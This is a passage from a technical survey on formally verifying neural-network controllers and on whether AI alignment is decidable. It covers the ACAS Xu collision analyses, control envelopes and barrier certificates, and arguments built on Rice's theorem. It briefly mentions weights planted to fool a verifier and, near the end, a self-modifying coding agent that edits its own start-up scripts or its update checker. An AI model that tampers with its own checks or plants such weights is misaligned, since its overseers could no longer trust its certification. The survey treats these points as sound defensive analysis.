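These are the sizes of the problems set, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much a proof covers. For an image classifier, a tool must typically determine whether any slight change to one picture can change the label. A proof for a network with 138 million parameters may therefore cover only slight changes to a single photograph, whereas a proof for a cruise controller has to cover every combination of distance and speed that the car might meet. Language models have billions of parameters, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot handle the very large networks used in many real applications.

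Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that shows it, since anyone can check that input by running the network. There is no equally simple way to check a verdict of "proved". ACT, one of the competing tools, tries to catch its own mistakes by comparing sampled runs of the network with the bounds it computed. An AI coding agent wrote almost all of vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months.

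### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the processor rounds nearly every operation. The rounding error is usually tiny, but it can be as large as the correct output. For example, the common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. Suppose one layer of a network adds 16,777,216 to its input x and the next layer subtracts it again. The output should be x, but in this format every x from 0 to 1 gives 0. A verifier that assumes real numbers could correctly prove that an input of 1 gives an output of 1, and the deployed network would still output 0.

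Training rarely produces weights like these, but someone could insert them to make a verifier approve a faulty network. Ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem, because the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the processor or software version.

VNN-COMP had to change its rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it met the specification to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers do not penalise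 the tools that claimed a proof. The rule makes verdicts repeatable, but it does not establish what another implementation of the same network would output in such a borderline case.

Engineers can leave a margin for rounding error. If rounding in the deployed network never shifts the output by more than 0.001, a proof that u stays within 0.099 of x establishes the limit of 0.1 for the real device. Someone must then justify the figure of 0.001 for the processor and software in use. The verifier also rounds numbers when it computes its bounds, but it can stay sound by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

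### Why the error grows from step to step

A loop with a limited number of steps resembles a large network. The cruise-control task has fifty steps, so its loop is like fifty copies of the controller in a row, with the equations of motion between them. Each copy has 100 neurons, which makes 5,000 in total. If every part is piecewise linear, a solver can in principle answer any question about such a chain. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves this even for several agents with memory.

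In practice, exact methods become slow as the chain gets longer, so most tools compute an enlarged reachable set for one step and start the next step from it. The two-neuron network shows what can go wrong. Let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and let the network steer the car back according to

next x = x − 0.5u.

Since u = x, each step halves the car's distance from the centre. If the car starts anywhere from −1 to 1, it is within 0.5¹⁰ metres (about a millimetre) of the centre after ten steps.

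If the verifier bounds x and u separately, and both can be anything from −r to r, then x − 0.5u can be anything from −1.5r to 1.5r. The range grows by half at every step, so after ten steps the calculation allows the car to be up to 58 metres from the centre. Every step of the calculation is sound, but it ignores how the steering depends on the car's position, so the worst case always has the controller steering the car further from the centre.

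The earlier linear bounds do better. For x between −r and r, they place u within r/2 of x, so the next x lies within r/4 of 0.5x. The range shrinks by a quarter at every step, which gives a final bound of 5.6 centimetres. Splitting the neurons gives the exact answer, as does using a slope of α = 1 instead of ½, although ½ was the best choice for bounding u − x. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN therefore tune their slopes to the quantity they have to bound.

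A second source of error is the shape of the sets. Many tools describe a set by a lower and an upper limit for each variable, which makes it a box. If the motion turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide as the square. After ten such turns, with a new box drawn around each result, the set is 32 times as wide, although the true set has only rotated. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that this effect is why their boxes did worse than the more flexible shapes of the program CORA on models of vehicles that change their heading.

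The error can prevent a tool from reaching a verdict. Sasaki and colleagues describe a task in which one spacecraft approaches another and has to obey a speed limit for 40 seconds. The motion looks stable in simulations, but the set that CORA computes grows so large over those 40 seconds that the result is "unknown".

### Splitting the whole loop

Akinwande and colleagues apply branch-and-bound to the entire chain of steps. They already had a way to enclose the equations of motion between piecewise-linear surfaces. Their program, CLIPPER, turns these surfaces into the same kind of linear bounds that verifiers use for neurons, so one calculation can cover both the controller and the physics. By default, it computes a box for each step. If the boxes are too large to prove the specification, it recomputes the critical steps with bounds written in terms of the starting state. This preserves the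 dependence that was lost in the lane example.

If that is not enough, CLIPPER can split a neuron or the set of states at any step, for instance into the cases where the car is left or right of the centre after step 15. It estimates which split would improve the final bound most and makes that one. On two of the tasks, allowing splits at later steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller by volume than making the same number of splits at the start.

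The tests used twelve tasks from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, the competition for control loops that Sasaki and colleagues report on. The tasks include the cruise controller, a pendulum, an aeroplane and a quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors). The systems have 2 to 12 state variables, the controllers have 50 to 512 neurons, and the proofs cover 10 to 50 steps. Eight of the specifications hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. For the other four, which are false, the test was only whether a tool could compute the reachable sets, and CLIPPER did so each time. CLIPPER managed every task that any of the five rival programs managed. The best rival, CORA, managed eight of the twelve.

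CLIPPER took half a second on the cruise controller, and the next fastest program took ten seconds. On a simple model of a car with a 500-neuron controller, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79. Two older programs that translate the entire loop into one exact optimisation problem took more than one hour and more than four hours. Every program failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

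In all twelve tasks, CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split. Most of the error came from the equations of motion, and the small neural network controllers added little. At this scale, the network is easier to handle than the equations of motion, even though the network is usually the reason for wanting a proof.

The balance changes when the controller works from camera images. Akinwande and colleagues also study an emergency brake controlled by a network that receives an artificial image of an obstacle. An earlier analysis of this system, by Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak, divided all combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells. It could chain at most three steps, or 0.15 seconds, before the combined network became too large, and then had to return to the grid of cells. For one version of the controller, 38.7 per cent of the cells were neither proved safe nor shown to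 be unsafe by simulation. Some of these cells can be proved safe without analysing the network. The braking command cannot be negative and drag also slows the car, so a slow car far from the obstacle will stop in time whatever the network does.

CLIPPER's results are all for versions of the systems that move in discrete steps, with the rate of change held at its starting value during each step. This simplification can change whether a specification holds. Four specifications fail in the simplified versions, but CORA proved in the 2026 competition that three of them, two for a cart with a rotating weight and one for the pendulum, hold for the continuous motion.

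In that competition, four programs worked on twelve systems in continuous time. One of them, CORA, proved the specification in 14 of 23 tasks, refuted it in 7 and left 2 unresolved. Most tasks took it under ten seconds, though it needed 33 seconds to prove the quadrotor's specification. For a cart that balances a pole, it succeeded only after shrinking the range of each starting value to 40 per cent of the original.

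The way a controller is trained can make its safety much easier to prove. In one task, two controllers steer a robot around an obstacle. The first was trained on single states, as is usual, and the second on whole sets of possible states, with a penalty for outputs that vary widely within a set. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first controller safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the second safe. A developer who intends to verify a controller would benefit from planning for verification before training.

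### ACAS Xu: five actions and 45 small networks

The best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for every situation in advance and stored it in a large table. They then trained neural networks to imitate the table using about a thousandth of the memory.

The system gives one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's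 heading relative to the drone's, and the speed of each aircraft.

A verifier can handle networks of this size, and Katz and colleagues used them to test Reluplex. A typical property is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. Reluplex proved this and similar properties, and researchers have used the networks to compare verifiers ever since. VNN-COMP still includes all 45 networks, with ten properties.

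None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. A network may advise a turn that is too weak or in the wrong direction, and a second later another network may advise something else. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that no encounter ends in a collision, which is the purpose of the system. They defined a collision as any state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, known in aviation as a near mid-air collision.

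The assumptions favour the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, which is 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and up to 1,200 for the intruder. The intruder flies straight ahead. The drone has perfect sensors and follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, which is beyond the range at which the system becomes active. A real system has to cope with much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

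To keep errors from growing, Bak and Tran changed the system slightly and worked backwards. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. A region of states then produces only finitely many inputs, so they could run the network on each one instead of bounding its output. Running the network also avoids the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic inside it, as long as the aircraft's computer gives the same results.

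The search starts from the collisions, divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the last advisory was, say, weak right. This calculation is exact for a known advisory. The search then runs the networks on those earlier states, keeps the states where the networks advise weak right, and goes back another second. If no states remain, nothing leads to that group of collisions. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a collision.

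Bak and Tran found such encounters in less than a minute of computing. When they replayed the encounters on the original system, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one of them, the intruder approaches at 1,113 feet per second while the drone flies at 140. The system advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keeps the drone turning right for almost a minute, until the aircraft are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or a sixth advisory, "do not turn", might help. None of the existing advisories does this, because "clear of conflict" lets the drone manoeuvre freely.

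A second encounter is more troubling because the system causes the collision. A fast intruder comes up from behind, but the drone is already moving out of its path. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had kept their courses. For the first seven seconds, the system advises "clear of conflict". When the distance falls below 55,000 feet, it begins to advise right turns, which lead the drone back into the intruder's path. After 61 seconds, the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

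The usual evaluation of such systems can miss this behaviour. It compares the number of collisions in a large set of simulated encounters with and without the system, so a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few new ones scores well.

A third case points to a flaw in how the networks receive their data. The direction to the intruder is an angle from −180 to 180 degrees. Both ends of this range mean "directly behind", but as network inputs they are as far apart as possible. As the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft late in a 159-second encounter, the advice jumps from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft collide. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause.

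### What the proof covered and what the simulations missed

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried the proof again for fast drones only. With a finer grid and drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the proof succeeded after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It showed that the system with rounded inputs was safe at these speeds for every permitted speed and heading of the intruder. The proof failed for drone speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.

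The proof covers only speeds around the speed of sound, so it is of little use for most drones. It also applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so anyone relying on it would have to install the rounding in the aircraft. Finally, it checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide forbidden zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

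For comparison, they also ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, with 150 million encounters at equal altitude and 150 million in which the aircraft start at different altitudes and converge. The first setting produced about 1,700 collisions and the second about seven. The simulations therefore showed that the system is unsafe, but they were misleading about where it is unsafe.

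| Encounter | Extreme speed | In simulated collisions | Found by working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal altitude | Fastest drone | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Equal altitude | Slowest intruder | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Converging altitudes | Fastest drone | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An engineer who had only the simulations might have wrongly concluded that the system is safe for drones faster than 500 feet per second, or for intruders slower than 900.

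### Why a complete list of actions was not enough

The action space of ACAS Xu is about as well specified as an action space can be. It consists of five advisories, each an exact turn rate, and the analysis assumes that the aircraft carries out each one perfectly. But an advisory, like the car's acceleration, is safe or unsafe only in a particular situation, so a reviewer who read the list would find nothing dangerous on it. In the encounter with the intruder from behind, the harmless advisory was on the list, and the networks chose it until they switched to right turns.

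A longer list does not remove the problem. ARCH-COMP includes a related system that tells a pilot to climb or descend and has nine advisories. The 2026 task covers ten seconds of flight from four initial climb rates. When the pilot always reacts in the worst permitted way, CORA proves the system safe for one rate and finds violations for the other three. With an average reaction, it proves the system safe for two rates and finds violations for the other two.

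Blocking the last bad action before a collision often doesn't help, because by then every action may be bad. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has not hit anything yet but is already going too fast to brake in time. The mistake happened several steps earlier, when the car was still far from the obstacle and accelerating looked harmless.

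Their program, ReachECO, uses a failed proof to find that earlier step. Like Bak and Tran, Kresse and colleagues work with controllers that round their inputs, so the state space consists of cells with one fixed action each. The program computes reachable sets forwards until one of them touches the forbidden region. It then looks for a different action in the cell just before. If none helps, it goes back one more step and looks for an action that lets the controller stay safe for two steps, then three, and so on. Two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so the program has to find a combination of repairs that resolves all the failures. It then changes only the affected cells and repeats the proof from the earliest step that the change could influence. In tests, it repaired unsafe controllers for a cruise-control task, a docking spacecraft and a car moving in two dimensions.

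## Proving safety for all time

A proof that the following car keeps its distance for 50 steps does not cover step 51. A longer analysis only moves the limit to step 500 or 5,000, and the error in the reachable sets usually grows too large long before then.

The analysis can stop if every state that the loop can reach next lies in a set already covered, because no new states can appear after that. In the lane-keeping example, this happens at the first step. A car that starts within one metre of the centre halves its distance from the centre at every step, so its position always stays between −1 and 1. The set of positions in that range is therefore an invariant.

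People can also propose an invariant directly, without any step-by-step analysis. A set of states J proves that the loop never fails if

- every permitted starting state is in J,
- one pass through the loop leads from any state in J only to states in J, and
- J contains no forbidden state.

The loop starts in J and each pass keeps it in J, so it never leaves. The calculation covers only one pass, so errors don't build up over time. But it has to start from all of J, which may include many states that the loop never visits, and someone has to find J first.

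The invariant J has to leave out every state from which a crash is unavoidable, so the safety condition itself is usually too weak to serve as J. The following car has crashed when the gap p reaches zero, so the safety condition is that p is above zero. A car that is one metre behind another and closing at thirty metres per second satisfies this condition but will break it within a twentieth of a second.

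### The following car, solved

Suppose the gap is p, the closing speed v is positive, and the rear car brakes at its maximum rate B. The closing speed falls to zero after v/B seconds, and the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) in that time. The car can therefore avoid a crash exactly when

p > v²/(2B).

This is the invariant. If v is zero or negative, the gap is not shrinking and p > 0 is enough.

Call p − v²/(2B) the margin. After t seconds of full braking, the gap is p − vt + ½Bt² and the closing speed is v − Bt, so the new margin is

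p − vt + ½Bt² − (v − Bt)²/(2B) = p − v²/(2B).

The terms with t cancel, so full braking keeps the margin constant. A car that starts with a positive margin and brakes fully never crashes.

Any other acceleration uses up some of the margin. If the car accelerates at the maximum rate A for a whole period T, the gap becomes p − vT − ½AT² and the closing speed v + AT. The invariant still holds afterwards only if

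p > vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B).

The first two terms are the distance lost during the period, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. The margin keeps shrinking while the car accelerates towards the one ahead, so if it is positive at the end of the period, it was positive throughout. The result therefore also rules out a collision between decisions, and it still holds if the next decision comes early.

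With v = 10, B = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.5, in metres and seconds, the braking distance is 10 metres. Full acceleration requires a gap of more than 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 metres. Holding the speed requires a gap of more than 15 metres, which comes from setting A to 0.

| Gap at a closing speed of 10 m/s | What the controller may do |
|---|---|
| 10 m or less | Nothing helps, because a crash is unavoidable |
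| Above 10 m, up to 15 m | Brake, and harder the smaller the gap (at 12 m, at 2.85 m/s² or more) |
| Above 15 m, up to 17.35 m | Also hold the speed or accelerate gently |
| Above 17.35 m | Choose any acceleration |

A rule like this, which gives the set of actions proved safe in each state, is called a control envelope. In the earlier example, it permits the car to accelerate from a gap of 20 metres, which leaves a gap of 14.75 metres and a closing speed of 11 metres per second. The margin is then 2.65 metres, and the envelope permits only braking at 2.45 metres per second squared or harder.

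### Keeping a neural network inside the envelope

The envelope usually allows the controller more than one action, and the remaining step is to prove that the network always chooses an action inside the envelope. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, separates this proof about the network from the proof about the physics.

Somebody first writes the envelope and the equations of motion in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. For the car, this description is a small program that chooses any acceleration the envelope allows, lets the cars move for at most T seconds, and repeats any number of times. The envelope that Teuber and colleagues use always allows full braking, allows zero acceleration under one condition, and allows other accelerations under a stricter one. A person then uses the proof assistant KeYmaera X to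 prove from an invariant that p stays above zero however often the program repeats. The logic can handle motion even when nobody can write down an exact solution to the equations.

A tool called ModelPlex next turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the accelerations allowed in it. What is left to prove about the network is that

for every state in the invariant, the network's action satisfies the formula.

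This is an open-loop question about a single decision. A verifier searches for a state inside the invariant where the network acts outside the envelope. Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such state exists, the loop with this network is safe for all time. The proof about the physics does not involve the network, so engineers can reuse it when they train another one.

But most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and the boundary of the envelope is curved because it contains v². Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curve between straight segments and split the question into linear ones. The verifier may then report a point that lies between the curve and a segment, which is not a real violation. To check each reported point, their program uses the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around it. Within that region, a solver can check the original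 curved condition without considering the whole network. The method is therefore sound and complete for deciding whether the network stays in the envelope, although its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

A network can leave the envelope and still never crash, because it may leave only in states that the loop never reaches, or because the envelope may be stricter than necessary. A violation therefore shows only that this proof fails. Somebody has to simulate the loop from the state where the violation occurs to see whether it ends in an accident.

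### What the method found

On the cruise controller, the program needed between 47 and 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list all its violations. The most detailed case study is of the collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. The system has a separate network, with 270 neurons in six layers, for each previous advisory. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had proved an envelope for this problem years earlier, so Teuber and colleagues could start from that result.

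They examined eight of the networks for an intruder in level flight, with height differences of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The two networks used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. The program took between two minutes and nearly an hour and a half to find the first violation. It then spent four to five hours on a typical network listing every region of violations, which numbered between 5,259 and 49,428. Developers could use such a list to retrain the network or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

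In one of the unsafe encounters, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate. Six seconds later, the aircraft have a near mid-air collision.

The two positive results leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", under which the pilot may do anything, and they apply only to intruders in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found violations in these two networks as well. They say that a shortage of networks that are safe for all time now holds back further case studies.

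### A dose limit for any number of doses

*Vancomycert* divides the work in a similar way for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. A network reads the drug's concentration in the blood, the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose every 12 hours. Each dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which the body gradually clears the drug. The invariant is that the concentration c is at most a limit C. The network has to choose each dose so that

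c + (peak concentration from the new dose alone) ≤ C.

The peak is proportional to the dose, so this condition is linear and an ordinary network verifier can check it. A proof in the proof assistant Rocq then covers all doses by induction. If the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, the amount left from earlier doses can only fall after the next dose is given, and the condition limits how much that dose adds.

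The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and was trained on simulated records of 50 patients. *Vancomycert* does not evaluate how well the network treats infections, and the theorem would also hold for a controller that never gave any drug. Rocq accepts the verifier's result as an axiom, without checking it, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the theorem.

The published equations also calculate the total concentration only from the doses the controller has given, omitting any drug already in the patient's blood at the start, although the first dose depends on it. This omission looks easy to fix, because the level of that initial drug also only falls, and the same induction works when the total includes it.

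### Barrier certificates

An invariant can also take the form of a function h that gives each state a number. The function is a barrier certificate if there are three numbers γ ≤ δ < η such that

- h(s) ≤ γ for every starting state s,
- h(s) ≥ η for every forbidden state s, and
- whenever h(s) ≤ δ, also h(s′) ≤ δ for every possible next state s′.

The states with h(s) ≤ δ then form an invariant. For the car, h can be the braking distance minus the gap, v²/(2B) − p. If the car starts with a margin of at least one metre, h starts at or below −1, while in a crash h is at least 0. A controller that always preserves the one-metre margin keeps h at or below −1, so the car never crashes.

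This function comes from school mechanics. For less familiar systems, researchers often train a second neural network to compute h. Training uses only sampled states, so a formal proof must then cover the entire state space, as *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains. The computation needed for the proof typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

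Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, avoid this growth for systems in which raising one value now never lowers any value later. Road traffic can behave like this: extra cars on one stretch of a motorway never lead to fewer cars on any stretch afterwards. If a state is forbidden because it has too many cars somewhere, adding cars leaves it forbidden. Alavi and colleagues divide the possible states into boxes and train a certificate that follows the same pattern. The corner of a box with the highest values leads to the worst result of any state in the box, so a few simulator queries at the corners are enough to check every state inside.

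This property, called monotonicity, makes it possible to use simulated runs to prove something about the states between them, which normally can't be done. Someone has to know from the physics that the system is monotone.

The largest example is a network of oscillators coupled like a power grid, with 13,659 state variables. Alavi and colleagues certified it in 787 seconds with 13,666 simulator queries, while one rival method had not converged after 12 hours and another ran out of memory. They also certified a motorway model with 1,000 variables. The car with a sensible controller is not monotone, because a smaller gap makes the controller brake harder, which lowers the speed. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so the method may extend beyond monotone systems.

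Some certificates guarantee properties other than safety. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a quadrotor with 10 state variables in 644 seconds. They proved that the controlled motion is contracting throughout a region, which roughly means that nearby flight paths inside it draw closer together at an exponential rate. They did not prove that the quadrotor stays in the region, and some simulated flights left it before returning. A contraction proof would also need an invariant to rule out a crash.

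### Loops that no program can settle

In all these proofs, a person or a training procedure supplied the invariant. Every safe loop has an invariant, since the set of all its reachable states is one, but a program may be unable to find it or even describe it.

The undecidability theorem of Akintunde and colleagues rules this out. The loops in their proof simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. The two real numbers used as memory store the tape's contents on either side of the symbol the machine is reading, and other variables store that symbol and the machine's internal state.

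One way to encode the tape on each side of the machine as a number is to use the symbols 0, 1 and 2 as decimal digits, starting with the cell nearest the machine. Suppose the left side is 0.21, the machine is reading a 1, and the right side is 0.102. The machine writes a 2 over the 1 and moves one cell to the right. The left side now includes the 2 and becomes (0.21 + 2)/10 = 0.221. Multiplying the right side by ten gives 1.02, so the machine is now reading a 1 and the right side becomes 0.02. Each move needs only multiplication or division by ten, addition, and a choice between a few cases. Both a ReLU network and a piecewise-linear environment model can do these operations, so Akintunde and colleagues can put the whole machine into either the agent or its environment.

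Strictly, their theorem is about whether a loop eventually reaches a region, here the one where the machine has halted. But the loop has one starting state and one response to each action, so it has only one trace, which either reaches the region or never does. A program that could always decide whether such a loop never reaches the region could therefore also decide whether it eventually does, and so solve the halting problem. If the halting region is the forbidden one, then whether the loop never fails is undecidable.

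If such a loop does fail, running it for long enough will reveal the failure, but no general method can confirm that a loop will never fail. So in any sound proof system whose proofs a computer can check, some loops never fail but have no proof of it. Otherwise, a program could run any loop while searching through all possible proofs, and it would eventually find either a failure or a proof that the loop never fails.

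None of this is about a particular practical controller. The following car has real-valued states and no time limit, but its safety proof fits on a page.

With a limit on the number of steps, the problem is decidable but still hard. Akintunde and colleagues place it in the class coNExpTime, so a computer can confirm a correctly guessed violation in exponential time. They also prove it PSpace-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size. All known general methods for such problems need exponential time in the worst case.

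### What finite precision changes

The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. The common 64-bit format holds about sixteen, so a computer using it would lose every symbol on the tape beyond roughly the sixteenth cell. If every variable in the controller and the environment model has finitely many possible values, the whole loop has finitely many states. A program can then determine whether the loop ever fails by following every transition until no new states appear.

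Rounding in the controller alone does not guarantee this, because an environment model that uses real numbers can contain the entire Turing machine. Such rounding did help Bak and Tran analyze ACAS Xu.

A system with finitely many states can still have far too many to search. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and a computer that checks a billion per second would need 585 years to check them all. A controller with one megabit of memory can be in 2^1,000,000 states. Finite precision makes searching systems of that size possible in principle, but an invariant that covers infinitely many states with one inequality is much more practical.

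### Rice's theorem, premise by premise

Several authors conclude from undecidability that nobody can verify an advanced AI system. They rely mainly on Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

No verifier can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do a given forbidden thing, because such a verifier could solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w in a harmless simulation and then does the forbidden thing. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts on w, so checking its safety would tell us whether M halts on w.

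This argument assumes that the verifier must judge every program, but a developer may want to certify only one agent. For any single program, a correct decision procedure exists, since either "always print yes" or "always print no" gives the right answer. The developer still has to find out which one is right, and Rice's theorem does not rule out finding a proof for that agent. Teuber and colleagues, for example, proved two collision-avoidance networks safe, within the limits they set.

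The theorem also assumes that the verifier always returns yes or no. A sound verifier may return "unknown" instead, and the developer can then discard the design and try another. Some safe agents will therefore never get a certificate, and these may include the most useful ones. Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a verifier could in principle search every state, but the search may take too long to be practical.

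A filter on shell commands does have to judge nearly arbitrary programs. It can still refuse every command it cannot prove harmless, but this will also block some harmless ones.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a related result about AI systems that answer questions. Let A be a system that judges whether programs halt and never makes a false claim. Consider a program that asks A whether the program itself halts, then runs forever if A answers "halts" and stops otherwise. If A answered "halts", it would be wrong, so it never gives that answer and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is never wrong can prove in a few lines that the program halts, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to solve everything that a human can provably solve, and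 conclude that A does not have it. Their result limits how much a reliable system can answer, but does not make the system unsafe, since A can say "don't know". It does not concern control loops.

### Designing the agent for the proof

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but object to how people use it. They argue that developers should build a system from parts with a proved property, combining them only in ways that preserve it, rather than train an arbitrary system and then try to verify it. This method yields infinitely many different systems, all proved to have the property.

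Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to halt. A feed-forward network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. A language model halts because the surrounding software stops its output after a set number of tokens. An agent calls the model repeatedly and might never stop, but a counter that ends the run after k rounds guarantees that it halts. They also suggest a reward that falls over time. This would be weaker than a counter, since a trained network may not choose the behaviour that earns the most reward.

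With the counter, whether the loop ever fails becomes a question about at most k rounds, which a program can in principle decide if each round has finitely many possible inputs. Melo and colleagues stress that this makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. Halting a control loop also stops only the agent, not its surroundings. A car keeps rolling when its controller switches off, and a program that a coding agent started may keep running after the agent has finished. A proof that the system never fails therefore still needs an invariant that holds after the agent stops, such as that the car is parked.

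The easiest invariant to prove is one that every available action preserves. For an office assistant in an isolated environment, one example is that the salary file is never in that environment. This holds for all time whatever the language model does, so the proof only has to cover the isolation software, which is an ordinary program with a fixed design. This method can realistically give an all-time guarantee for an agent with billions of parameters, but only for properties that can be enforced just by limiting the available actions.

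### Agents that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that such replies fail for AGI, which he takes to mean a system that can compute anything computable and rewrite itself without restriction. Against the appeal to finite memory, he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can decide whether a property holds in all finite configurations of hardware and surroundings. But a developer with one particular computer needs to check only one fixed configuration, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a program can do this for any such configuration, though perhaps not in a feasible time.

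Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns verifiers that check an agent's behaviour on finitely many inputs. For any such verifier, some program behaves well on all the inputs it checks and badly on others. This is a sound objection to testing. He extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that nobody can inspect infinitely many behaviours. But a network verifier uses the weights as well as the outputs. In the two-neuron example, two cases were enough to cover every input from −1 to 1.

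Self-modification is the most serious part of the argument, because a verified agent may turn into a different program. Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification with a rule that computes each new version from the current one. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will alter its safety status. He concludes that, under the same conditions, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the current one is known to be.

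That conclusion does not follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule removes all its answers except the one for input 0. The next version of any safe program is therefore unsafe, so a procedure that always answers "unsafe" is right every time. The difficulty in the theorem comes from programs whose present safety is unknown.

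The conclusion does hold for other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and each new version treats input 0 as the old version treated input 1. We then can't infer from the old version's safety whether the new one is safe, and the proof of Rice's theorem still applies. Self-modification can therefore make it impossible to certify safety in advance when both the program and the rule are arbitrary.

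Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem may not apply if the agent can change itself only in a small, fixed set of ways, and developers can build a system with that restriction. They can also check each new version before it takes over. If a car's controller retrains overnight, the proof of the envelope remains valid, and the verifier only has to show that the new network stays inside it. The old network keeps driving until that proof succeeds. The controller can keep changing forever and always have a valid certificate. Gumbau Mezquita would count it as narrow AI because its changes are restricted, so the conflict he describes between safety and generality depends partly on his definition of generality.

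He also argues that a supervisor would have to be as capable as the agent, and would then need a supervisor of its own. This applies to a supervisor that must work out for itself whether a change is safe. If the agent must supply a proof with each change, a small fixed program can check it, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the agent then cannot make safe changes whose proofs are too long. This limit makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

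If an agent can modify itself, the proof must cover every way it can change. A coding agent that can edit its own start-up scripts, or the program that checks its updates, can become something that nobody has verified. The invariant must therefore include that the checker is unaltered and that every new version has passed its check. If the agent's program stays fixed and only reads notes the agent keeps for itself, those notes are part of the state, and the proof must hold for anything the agent might have written in them.

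## The model of the environment that every proof assumes

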